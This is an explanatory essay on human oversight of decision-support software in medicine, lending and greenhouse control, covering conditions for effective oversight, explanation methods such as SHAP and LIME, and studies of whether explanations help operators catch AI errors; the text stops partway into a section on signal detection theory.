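# Human oversight of algorithmic decision-support systems

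## What is a decision-support system, and what is its operator expected to do?

A *decision-support system* is software that scores, ranks or recommends, and leaves a person to make or approve the decision. Hospitals use such systems to flag suspicious scans, lenders to estimate whether an applicant will repay, and employment offices to sort job seekers by how much help they need. In the related practice of *automated management*, software carries out its own decisions, such as when to water a crop or heat a greenhouse, while a person supervises. Some of these systems learn from data, and others follow rules that a programmer wrote. Organisations that use any of them usually rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes.

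The operator's job is called human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, a set criterion or the law calls for it. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody has to assign the job and train people for it, so a doctor who merely happens to have the screen open is not overseeing the system.

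The problem is older than machine learning. Credit scoring had been around for more than 50 years when the OCC, which regulates US national banks, sent them a bulletin about its concerns, and growers have had automatic climate control for decades. Much of the vocabulary comes from engineers who studied remotely operated machines and aircraft. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces one of the earliest "loops" to a drawing by Thomas Sheridan and colleagues, in which a machine controls itself while a person monitors or reprograms it through an outer circuit. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation": the work left over for people is often harder than before, and they get less practice at it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) starts from the similar idea that automation changes what people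 do and doesn't simply replace them.

### A doctor, a loan officer and a grower

Gaube and colleagues use the example of a patient who arrives at an emergency department after a fall. The doctor orders a CT scan of the head, and software analyses the images, highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency doctor then looks at the scan and decides whether to treat. The possible failures they list are a missed bleed, a late diagnosis and an unnecessary intervention.

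The loan officer's role looks much the same on paper. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a lending company where an AI model makes recommendations on small-business loans and human officers decide. The standard view, given in *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), is that the officer can account for exceptional circumstances, such as a recent change of job or a temporary hardship. More broadly, officers may hold *soft information*, meaning relevant knowledge that is missing from the model's inputs because it is hard to codify. Liu's discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man* lists business prospects, family support, referrals, and the story behind a lawsuit or a dip in cash flow. Officers often gather soft information in person. In the lending that *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) describes, they visit small firms that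 have no credit history, check the application against what they see, and write an assessment for the underwriters who approve or reject the loan. Once an officer has written soft information down, however, a default model can use the text as an input.

In a greenhouse, the software does more of the work. Growers usually choose set points, which are target values for conditions such as temperature, based on the state of the crop and their own experience, and a computer runs the equipment to reach them. The rules can be simple. One controller in *GreenLight-Gym* (2024), a simulator for testing greenhouse control, turns on the heating when the air drops below 19.5 °C in the light period or 16.5 °C in the dark, and opens the roof vents when the air is 5 °C above target or the humidity passes 85%. A grower can use a thermometer to check that it follows the temperature rules. In *AGROS*, a research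 project at Wageningen in the Netherlands, Dieleman, Petropoulou and colleagues also built a controller that learned to choose the set points itself by trial and error over millions of simulated attempts. They call it a "black box". It receives data on the weather and the indoor climate but no feedback from the plants, so a grower who walks the rows can see problems that the controller has no data on. People also still have to check that the sensors are accurate.

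The doctor, the loan officer and the grower are all *operators*, the people who use or supervise the system at work. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts the system to use and employs or instructs the operator, such as the hospital or the bank. On a family farm, the operator and deployer may be the same person. The provider builds the software, and may be neither the operator nor the deployer. The *decision subject* is the person the decision is about, such as the patient, the loan applicant or the benefit claimant. A greenhouse system has no decision subject who could complain about a bad decision. *Contestability* is a decision subject's practical ability to challenge an output, have somebody review it and get it changed.

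The two greenhouse controllers also differ in *interpretability*, the degree to which a person can understand why a model gave an output and predict what it will do next. The thermostat-like rules are highly interpretable. The learned controller is an *opaque model*, meaning that a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output. It is opaque because it is too complex, but a credit score can be opaque simply because the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. An *explanation* is more limited than interpretability and consists of information shown with an output to indicate what drove it, such as a heat map over a scan, a list of weighted factors, or a counterfactual ("with 5,000 less debt, the model would have recommended approval"). *IOGRUCloud* (Vakhnovskyi, 2026) describes a greenhouse platform that can advise a grower to cut the night temperature by 1.5 °C, give a reason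 related to the plants' stage of growth, and add that the advice rests on 23 similar cycles with a confidence of 76%. This information is useful, but it would not let the grower predict next week's advice.

Several terms describe how operators respond to a system's output. An *override* is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation or stops its action. Overrides are not good in themselves, and banks have long monitored them. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process* treats frequent overrides as a sign that the scoring system doesn't match the lender's own policy, and warns that inconsistent ones may amount to unlawful discrimination. *Automation bias* means following a system's wrong output, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting or discounting algorithmic advice that is at least as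 good as the human alternative. *Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, but this definition leaves open how the operator is supposed to tell the difference.

### Advice, veto and monitoring

What happens when an operator does nothing shows how much power they have. If the emergency doctor ignores the highlighted scan, no diagnosis is made, because the software only gives advice that a person must act on. A lender's system might instead send out each refusal at five o'clock unless an officer stops it. This is automation that a person can veto, and inaction counts as approval. In a third kind of system, the decision has already taken effect by the time anyone sees it. The person only monitors, and can repair the damage or change the settings for next time.

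In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call a person a "gate" if the process needs their approval and a "switch" if they can interrupt a process that otherwise runs by itself. These roles correspond to adjacent levels on the well-known scale of automation. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to object before going ahead. Baum and Laux argue that this is a difference in kind, because at level 6 the decision no longer depends on anyone having looked at it. They class monitoring, like the switch, as a corrective role. Someone who reviews logs afterwards or sets limits in advance can shape later decisions but cannot correct one that is going wrong now.

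The phrase "human in the loop" blurs these distinctions. Baum and Laux point out that people use it both for an annotator who labels training data and for a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. *Humanwashing* argues that we learn little about who controls what from knowing that a human is in, on or next to a loop.

One product can also operate at several points on the range. Vakhnovskyi, whose company sells the greenhouse platform, sets out four levels for it. At the first, it only raises alerts. At the second, it recommends actions, which the operator can accept, dismiss, schedule or ask it to explain. At the third, it acts alone within limits. By default, it can depart from the plan by up to 2 °C in temperature, 5% in humidity and 20% in irrigation volume. It may not change day length or move the crop to its next growth stage, because those changes affect the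 plants irreversibly. The fourth level is full autonomy, which the platform allows only after three complete growth cycles with documented outcomes. At the third level, the platform logs every action so that the grower can undo it. Undoing a setting can't reverse the effects of a hot night on the crop, so the limits chosen beforehand probably protect it better than the undo button does.

An operator can also have different powers over different parts of the same machine. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the driver must confirm a lane change and can overrule the route, but emergency braking happens too fast to veto. The driver can only adjust the brakes' sensitivity in advance.

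An operator's formal power over a decision can differ from their real influence on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which enforces privacy rules in the EU's own institutions, warns in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) that a process is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a system produced it. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this, and recommends that deployers treat a system as if it ran by itself when operators rely heavily on its recommendations. Baum and Laux similarly argue that a person who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgment, is causally necessary to each approval but oversees nothing. A well-prepared person with only a veto may protect people better.

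### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They define an overseer as effective if and only if four conditions hold, each of which a person needs to reliably avert a risk. The overseer must have causal power (some available action would avert the risk), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation to be aware of the risk and the action), self-control (they can actually carry the action out) and fitting intentions (they want to do so).

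Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan to a baker whose income fell for three months. The income fell because the baker's oven broke. The baker has since replaced it and the customers are back, so the operator should override the recommendation.

If the officer's screen has an override button but head office reinstates every refusal overnight, the officer lacks causal power. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a "pseudo-option" and compare it to a stop button that doesn't work. If the button works but the bank ends its site visits and shows the officer only a score, the officer lacks epistemic access, because they could save the loan but don't know that it needs saving.

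Self-control, in this account, mostly concerns attention and the freedom to follow through on a choice. An officer may overlook the baker's letter about the oven because the file is the sixtieth of the day. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job that could be so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Finally, an officer's intentions may not fit the role. An officer who has read the letter with full attention may still let the refusal stand because the bank demands a written report for each override but none for agreeing with the software, or because the officer dislikes the baker.

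Real deployments can fail to meet several conditions for effective oversight at once. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers had formal authority to override it. But according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when an override was appropriate, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

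The deployer created most of these obstacles, which affects who is to blame when oversight fails. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, and that effective oversight requires this responsibility plus fitting intentions. If they are right, an adviser whose manager forbids overrides is not responsible for the wrong category, whatever the job description says. Organisations may still find it convenient to hold the adviser responsible. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a failure and so shields the technology.

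An overseer's intentions can also conflict without anyone behaving badly. The doctor reading the scan is both part of the diagnostic process and the person checking it, and a doctor with a full waiting room has a reason not to look for problems. Baum and Laux suggest adding a second, independent overseer at another level of the organisation. In Gaube and colleagues' head-scan example, that would be a senior radiologist who audits past decisions, or a safety officer who watches for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that better-designed, more satisfying work could make overseers more likely to have appropriate intentions, though it can't screen out ill will.

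The definition's weak spot is the word "sufficient" in its conditions on power and knowledge. Sterz and colleagues leave it vague on purpose, because a factory robot may need a stop button while a tool that ranks university applicants may need only a way to disregard its ranking. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't try to say how much is enough. In a later checklist, EDPS (2026) ties the amount to the risk to people's rights, with more formal and fail-safe oversight where that risk is high. That is sensible, but it still describes what an overseer should have, and judging whether the overseer does any good requires looking at results.

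### Two tests of success

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had physicians classify heart sounds with the help of an increasingly faulty AI. They propose two tests by which oversight may count as successful. The first is whether the person and the system together are more accurate than the system alone, and the second is whether they are at least as accurate as the person alone.

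These can be far apart, as an invented example shows. A hospital reads 100 head scans. The software alone would get 90 right and the doctor alone 80. Working with the software, the doctor corrects 4 of its 10 errors but also overrules 8 of its 90 right answers, so the pair gets 90 + 4 − 8 = 86 right. Then the hospital replaces its scanner, and the software alone gets only 60 right on the new images. The doctor corrects 16 of its 40 errors and overrules 4 right answers, so the pair gets 60 + 16 − 4 = 72 right.

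| Right out of 100 | System alone | Doctor alone | Together | Better than the system alone? | No worse than the doctor unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 90 | 80 | 86 | No | Yes |
| New scanner | 60 | 80 | 72 | Yes | No |

The doctor's intervention reduces the number of correct diagnoses by four with the old scanner and increases it by a net twelve with the new one. Even with the new scanner, patients would be better off if the hospital switched the software off.

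For a yes-or-no question like this one, the operator and system together pass the first test if the operator corrects more errors than they introduce. They pass the second if the operator does no worse with the software than alone. If the system is better alone, the first test is harder, because any pair that beats the system also beats the unaided person. If the person is better alone, the second is harder, because any pair that matches the person also beats the system. A pair that does better than either could alone achieves what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, the most demanding of their three forms of effective oversight. The other two are detecting errors and taking over when the system fails.

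Schlicker and colleagues join their two tests with an "or", which is lenient. Read literally, it makes the hospital a success with both scanners, including the one that leaves its patients worse off. It seems better to choose the test based on what would happen otherwise. A bank that could run its credit model without officers needs the first test, because it wants to know whether employing the officers is worthwhile. A hospital whose doctors would otherwise read scans unaided needs the second.

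Both tests also have the faults of the measure they use. Plain accuracy counts a missed haemorrhage and a false alarm as one error each, though doctors would not consider them equally serious. A greenhouse has no list of right answers, so a grower would have to compare yield or profit instead. The second test requires measuring how well people perform without the system, which gets harder once everyone is used to working with it.

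## What can an explanation tell an operator about an opaque model?

An operator can improve on a system only by telling its errors from its right answers, and an output without an explanation gives little help with that. In *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) points out that a person would usually have to repeat the inference behind a numerical score to check it. A loan officer who sees "default risk 34%" can't do this. Barot describes a 1999 experiment in which people received marketing forecasts as scores or percentages. They mostly ignored the reliable forecasts, and when they tried to improve on the system, they did no better than it had.

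People who check a system's decisions want to know how it made them. In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, and they asked for four things, including insight into the AI's decisions. According to *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), a deployer can provide this insight by using a model that is simple enough to read or by attaching an explanation to each output of an opaque model.

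### Models that a person can read

A *scorecard* is a list of facts with points attached. A lender might add 20 points for a recent late payment and 15 for a credit card close to its limit, and refuse anyone with more than 30. A *rule list* runs from top to bottom and stops at the first rule that applies: refuse if the applicant is bankrupt, otherwise approve if their savings exceed the loan, otherwise send the file to an officer. A *decision tree* asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and each answer determines the next question.

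If these models are short, the officer can see all of the logic and work out by hand what would happen to a different applicant. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, remark that a simple model is its own best explanation. But a scorecard with 200 lines is not simple, and even much shorter models may be hard to follow. In a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw every weight in a formula with eight inputs were worse at predicting its outputs than people who saw no weights.

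### Explanations added afterwards

Suppose a lender's opaque model estimates a typical applicant's default risk at 10%. Late payments alone raise the estimate to 18%, high card use alone to 16%, and the two together to 34%. The lender refuses anyone above 20%. A loan officer wants to know why an applicant with both problems is 24 percentage points above the typical applicant.

*Shapley values* divide those 24 points between the two factors. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players, and Lundberg and Lee built an explanation tool called SHAP on it. The difficulty is that a factor's contribution depends on the order in which we add the factors. If late payments come first, they add 8 points (from 10% to 18%) and card use adds the other 16. If card use comes first, it adds 6 points and late payments add 18. The Shapley value is the average over all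 orders:

- Late payments: (8 + 18) / 2 = 13 points
- High card use: (16 + 6) / 2 = 11 points

For any number of factors, the share of factor *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where F is the set of all factors and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out *i*. The term v(S) is the model's output when it has only the factors in S, and |S| is the number of factors in the group. The second bracket is therefore what factor *i* adds to the group. The first is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. With two factors, both proportions are one half.

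Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of additive shares has three attractive properties: the shares add up to the model's output, a missing factor gets no share, and a factor's share never falls when the model changes to make that factor count for more. Calculating the shares exactly takes a lot of computation because thirty factors form more than a billion groups, so software usually estimates them from a sample.

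A *local surrogate* is a simple model that imitates the opaque one around a single case. The LIME method makes altered copies of the applicant's file, runs each through the opaque model, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Two yes-or-no factors allow only four possible files. If all four count equally, the best-fitting formula starts at 7.5% and adds 13 percentage points for late payments and 11 for high card use. These weights match the Shapley shares, but the formula gives the applicant a risk of 31.5%, while the opaque model gives 34%.

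| Late payments | High card use | Opaque model | Baseline plus Shapley shares | Equal-weight surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Yes | No | 18% | 23% | 20.5% |
| No | Yes | 16% | 21% | 18.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 34% | 34% | 31.5% |

A *counterfactual* gives a change to the inputs that would reverse the decision. Without the late payments the risk would be 16%, and without the high card use it would be 18%, so either change would get the loan approved.

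An officer who had only the Shapley shares could easily get this wrong by subtracting 11 points from 34% and concluding that the applicant would still be refused at 23%. Ten of the applicant's 24 points arise only because the two problems occur together, so removing either problem removes all 10. Shapley values divide up a prediction the model has already made, and they are a poor guide to what it would predict for a different file.

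Counterfactuals describe the model rather than the borrower, so an applicant who moves the card debt to an unrecorded loan from a cousin would get approval without becoming more likely to repay. There may also be many counterfactuals, and the software's designer decides which ones people see. Counterfactuals probably suit the applicant, who may have a legal right to reasons, better than they suit the officer.

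For images, the usual explanation is a *heat map*, which colours the regions that most affected the output. Some methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. LIME instead divides the picture into patches and replaces some of them with the average of the neighbouring pixels. Either way, a heat map shows where the important region is but not which feature of it affected the output. A bright area over the left lung could reflect fluid, an old scar or a label that the hospital stuck on the film.

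*Similar-case explanations* show past cases that resemble the current one, or the training examples that most influenced the model. The lender could show the officer 50 earlier borrowers with late payments and high card use, of whom 17 defaulted. The greenhouse advice based on 23 similar growing cycles included this type of explanation. These explanations give the operator real outcomes, but how useful they are depends on what the software counts as similar. The baker with the broken oven would match other people who had three bad months, whatever the cause.

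Suppose the late-payment record is false because a bank attached another customer's missed payments to this applicant's file. The model receives the same inputs, so it still gives 34%. The Shapley shares are still 13 and 11 points, and the counterfactual is still that the loan would be approved without the late payments. Both explanations describe the model correctly, but the officer can't tell from them whether the record is false. They do show that the record is worth checking, because correcting it would reverse the decision. The officer needs the applicant's bank statements to find the error.

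### Where explanations go wrong

Explanations often describe the model incorrectly, though the discussion so far has assumed otherwise. Researchers call such explanations *unfaithful*. The surrogate in the table is unfaithful for a person with late payments but low card use, because it gives 20.5% and refuses, while the model gives 18% and approves. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME has this problem in general. Its designers chose its settings by rule of thumb, and with those settings the formula may not match the model even for the applicant it is meant to explain.

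The settings also affect the weights. If the applicant's own file counts twice as much as a file with one change and four times as much as the file with two, the surrogate's weights rise from 13 and 11 to about 14.7 and 12.7. That difference would hardly matter to an officer, but with dozens of inputs the order of the reasons could change. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same output. An operator with two conflicting lists has no obvious way to choose between them, and a deployer could display whichever one looks better.

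Shapley values also depend on the baseline. The example compares the applicant with someone who has neither problem and whose risk is 10%. If the lender instead compares the applicant with other people who have high card use, whose risk is 16%, the gap is 18 points and late payments account for all of it. Neither answer is a mistake, because "why 34% and not 10%?" and "why 34% and not 16%?" are different questions. However, an officer who sees only the list of shares may not know which comparison was used. Image methods also need a baseline, since someone has to decide whether a "missing" patch should be black, grey or blurred.

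When inputs are correlated, an explanation depends on which applicants the software averages over. Most models can't run with a blank input, so to hide card use, the software averages the model's outputs over possible values of card use. Suppose that 20% of all applicants have high card use, but 75% of late payers do. For an applicant with late payments, the model's output is 34% with high card use and 18% without. Averaging over all applicants gives 0.2 × 34 + 0.8 × 18 = 21.2%, while averaging over late payers gives 0.75 × 34 + 0.25 × 18 = 30%. Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP averages over late payers in this case, but several shortcuts for calculating it assume that inputs are independent, which amounts to averaging over all applicants.

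Neither choice is clearly right. The first can base the explanation on how the model handles combinations of inputs that almost never occur, such as a pregnant man. The second can give credit to an input that the model ignores. If a model relied only on card use, it would still give late payers a higher average risk than other people, so late payments would get some of the credit. An officer checking whether the model used postcodes could therefore get the wrong answer.

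Language models can generate explanations that read as if a thoughtful colleague had written them. Many produce a "reasoning trace", a long stretch of intermediate text, before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites evidence that these traces need not reflect the computation behind the answer, and that the correctness of a trace is only loosely related to the correctness of the answer. Big AI companies also tend to show users a summary instead of the trace. Barot describes tests of a model that was very good at choosing medical diagnoses but often misread the images, and so gave flawed reasons for correct answers. A doctor who noticed the flaw might reject a correct diagnosis.

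Readers can't easily tell which reasons are genuine. Palod and colleagues asked people whether various explanations had helped them understand how an AI reached its answer. The explanations people rated highest, with 83% of responses favourable, came from a different model that had been given the answer and told to argue for it. People rated the AI's actual reasoning traces lowest, at 56.5%.

### Should deployers use only readable models?

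The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining opaque models and use readable ones instead. She reasoned that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the operator doesn't know where. Rudin also called the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for many problems, particularly those with orderly data and meaningful variables, such as criminal records. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also cite several studies in which simple models were as accurate as complex ones.

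The main objection to using readable models instead is that they are sometimes less accurate. Lundberg and Lee write that on large modern datasets, the most accurate models are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. If a readable model misses more haemorrhages, patients are worse off even though the doctor understands the model better.

The credit example supports both sides. A scorecard that only adds points for separate facts can't reproduce the model, because late payments and high card use together add more risk than the sum of their separate effects. But one extra line fixes this. A scorecard that starts at 10 and adds 8 for late payments, 6 for high card use and another 10 for having both matches the opaque model exactly. Finding the lines that matter is difficult, because a hundred yes-or-no inputs form 4,950 pairs, and a scorecard that included them all would be as hard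 to follow as the model it replaced.

Rudin's case for readable models seems strong for lending, where the inputs are a few dozen facts with obvious meanings. A lender that wants to use an opaque model should at least have to show that a readable one did worse. The case is weaker for head scans, because a pixel means nothing by itself and nobody can write a short scorecard for a million of them.

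### Do explanations help people spot wrong advice?

A readable model doesn't guarantee that its operator will notice errors, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in four experiments with 3,800 online participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but the model used either two inputs or eight, and only some participants saw its weights. Those who saw a two-input model with its weights were the best at predicting its outputs, but they were no better at following it when they should have. Everyone would have done better on average by copying the model.

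The last apartment tested whether participants would catch a bad prediction. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom. Participants with a transparent model could see this weight, yet they corrected the price less than the others did. The most likely cause is information overload. In another experiment, participants saw a note about the apartment's odd layout, and the disadvantage of the transparent model essentially disappeared. People with transparent models also did better when they made their own estimates before seeing the model.

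*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) identifies a flaw in earlier research that seemed to favour explanations. In the studies it reviews, explanations made people more accurate, but the AI alone would have been more accurate still. In one study, participants identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with AI help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. An explanation can produce a gain like this just by persuading people to agree with the AI more often.

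Researchers recruited 1,626 people for tasks at which people and AI were about equally good: judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. Together they scored 89% when the AI displayed its confidence, and 88% when it also highlighted the words behind its judgment. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence alone on any task, even when experts wrote the explanations.

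The averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's errors on the book reviews on their own, and so learned to rely on it less.

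These participants were amateurs with little at stake. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They judged two cases unaided and then six with AI predictions, three of them from deliberately biased models. About half also saw heat maps.

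The clinicians were 73.0% accurate unaided. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. The estimated benefit of heat maps under biased advice was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The true benefit could therefore be zero or moderately large, but even a 7.2-point benefit would not offset the 11.3-point loss.

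One model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The University of Michigan's e-HAIL site shows the X-ray of a patient who did not have pneumonia. The highlighted areas are outside the lungs, but some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. The heat maps contained a clue to the bias, but to use it, a clinician had to realise that a bright patch on bone meant the model was relying on the wrong thing. Even then, an irrelevant reason doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, because some patients that age do have pneumonia.

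Smaller studies of specialists also found little benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed data on expert dermatologists and found that explanations added nothing to plain advice. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), explained advice influenced the drug doses chosen by 86 intensive-care doctors no more than plain advice did. The doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were had no relation to whether the explanations changed their prescriptions.

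Some positive findings come from studies that could not have detected harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anything that made people agree with the AI more often would look like an improvement.

More recent experiments measure responses to right and wrong advice separately. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. They did not help people reject wrong advice, which people did 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

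The same experiment tested a different form of transparency. The AI assessed each car once from its photographs and once from its specifications, and some participants saw both assessments as well as the combined verdict. When the two agreed, people took this as confirmation, although the researchers had arranged for the AI to be no more accurate in those cases. Seeing the agreement cut the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%, while seeing a disagreement had almost no effect.

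Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, investigated why explanations have such mixed effects. In their experiment, 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars cost more than $15,000, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. About half of them also saw SHAP explanations. The researchers altered some inputs so that the AI, normally 98% accurate, was right only half the time. On average, participants switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one about once and corrected their own mistake 0.6 times, so the advice did more harm than good.

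Participants who saw explanations found the AI somewhat more transparent, and Matschak and colleagues estimate that this perception had two opposing effects on how often people adopted wrong answers. The direct effect was a reduction (a coefficient of −0.255). But people who found the AI transparent also thought it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and these attitudes were associated with adopting more wrong answers (+0.428). The net effect was +0.173, so people who found the AI more transparent tended to adopt more wrong answers overall.

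This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers assigned the explanations at random, but they measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire, so some other trait could make a person both trusting and easily led. The direct correlation between seeing explanations and adopting wrong answers was weak (0.105), and chance alone would produce one at least that strong in about one in seven samples of this size.

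Palod and colleagues tested explanations from language models on school leavers who lacked the training to solve difficult science and maths problems themselves. Each version of the test had 25 participants, who each judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
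| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people regardless of correctness, and that only two-sided arguments help them tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't clearly support this. Traces raised the acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left the acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so people with traces were as accurate overall as people with two-sided arguments, at 60.4%. People with two-sided arguments did better on wrong answers by about seven points, but each percentage rests on roughly 100 judgments, so the difference could be due to chance. Two-sided arguments are promising but need a larger trial.

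Most participants in the online experiments had no training in the task, unlike the loan officers and the dairy and rice farmers in other studies of explanations. But the clinicians were trained, and explanations didn't reliably help them catch errors either. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations didn't improve it further.

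### When an explanation makes an error checkable

Explanations that merely persuade can still raise accuracy if the system is usually right. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, showing the two separate assessments made people 4.9 percentage points more likely to follow correct advice and 6.1 points less likely to reject wrong advice. With an AI that is right 75 times out of 100, this adds 75 × 0.049 = 3.7 correct decisions and loses 25 × 0.061 = 1.5, a net gain of about two. If the AI were right only 50 times out of 100 and people reacted the same way, the display would add 2.5 correct decisions and lose 3.1. Persuasion therefore helps least when a system has started to fail, which is when the deployer most needs operators to notice the failure.

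To catch an error, the operator needs something to compare with the output. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) distinguishes whether an explanation helps a person predict the model from whether it helps them judge if a particular answer is correct. The two-input apartment model helped people predict its output but didn't help them judge whether that output was correct. The paper also summarises an argument by Fok and Weld (2024) that explanations rarely help a person and an AI together do better than either alone, because explanations rarely give the person a way to verify the answer.

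Some explanations include information the operator can check, such as a temperature reading that a grower can compare with a thermometer. If a lender's software gives the bank and dates for the late payments, the loan officer can ask for the statements and may discover that the payments were someone else's. The officer can't do this with "Late payments: 13 points", even if the number is accurate. The operator also needs enough knowledge to make the comparison, which the clinicians who saw highlighted bones did not always have.

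Studies of language models have had similar results. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers about documents. Those who saw the passages that the software had retrieved relied on the AI less than people who had only the document. Those who saw an explanation written by a language model relied on the AI more and missed errors as a result. When the answer was a list or a summary drawn from several places, people with either aid were slightly less accurate than people who had only the document. Kim and colleagues (2025), cited by Palod and colleagues, found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones.

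But checking takes time, and people often skip it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that links to sources can reduce overreliance on AI, but few people open them. An officer on the sixtieth file of the day may not ask for the bank statements, even when the suspicious payment is at the top of the screen.

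## How well can operators tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones?

An officer who does ask for the bank statements will sometimes doubt an output that is right. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, therefore analyse error-catching with *signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed for judgments based on imperfect evidence, such as whether a faint sound was really there. In oversight, the "signal" is an error by the system, which may be an inaccurate output or an unfair one. Each case then has one of four outcomes:

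| | Operator overrides | Operator follows |
|---|---|---|
| System is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| System is right | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The *hit rate* (H) is the share of the system's errors that the operator overrides, and the *false-alarm rate* (F) is the share of its right answers that the operator overrides. Both rates depend on the operator's *sensitivity*, which is how well they can tell errors from right answers, and on their *threshold*, which is how much evidence of an error they need before they override. A loan officer who overrides at the slightest doubt will catch more errors than an equally sensitive colleague with a higher threshold, but will also override more right answers.

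The usual version of the theory assumes that errors and right answers arouse varying amounts of suspicion, which form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas for sensitivity and for the threshold, c:

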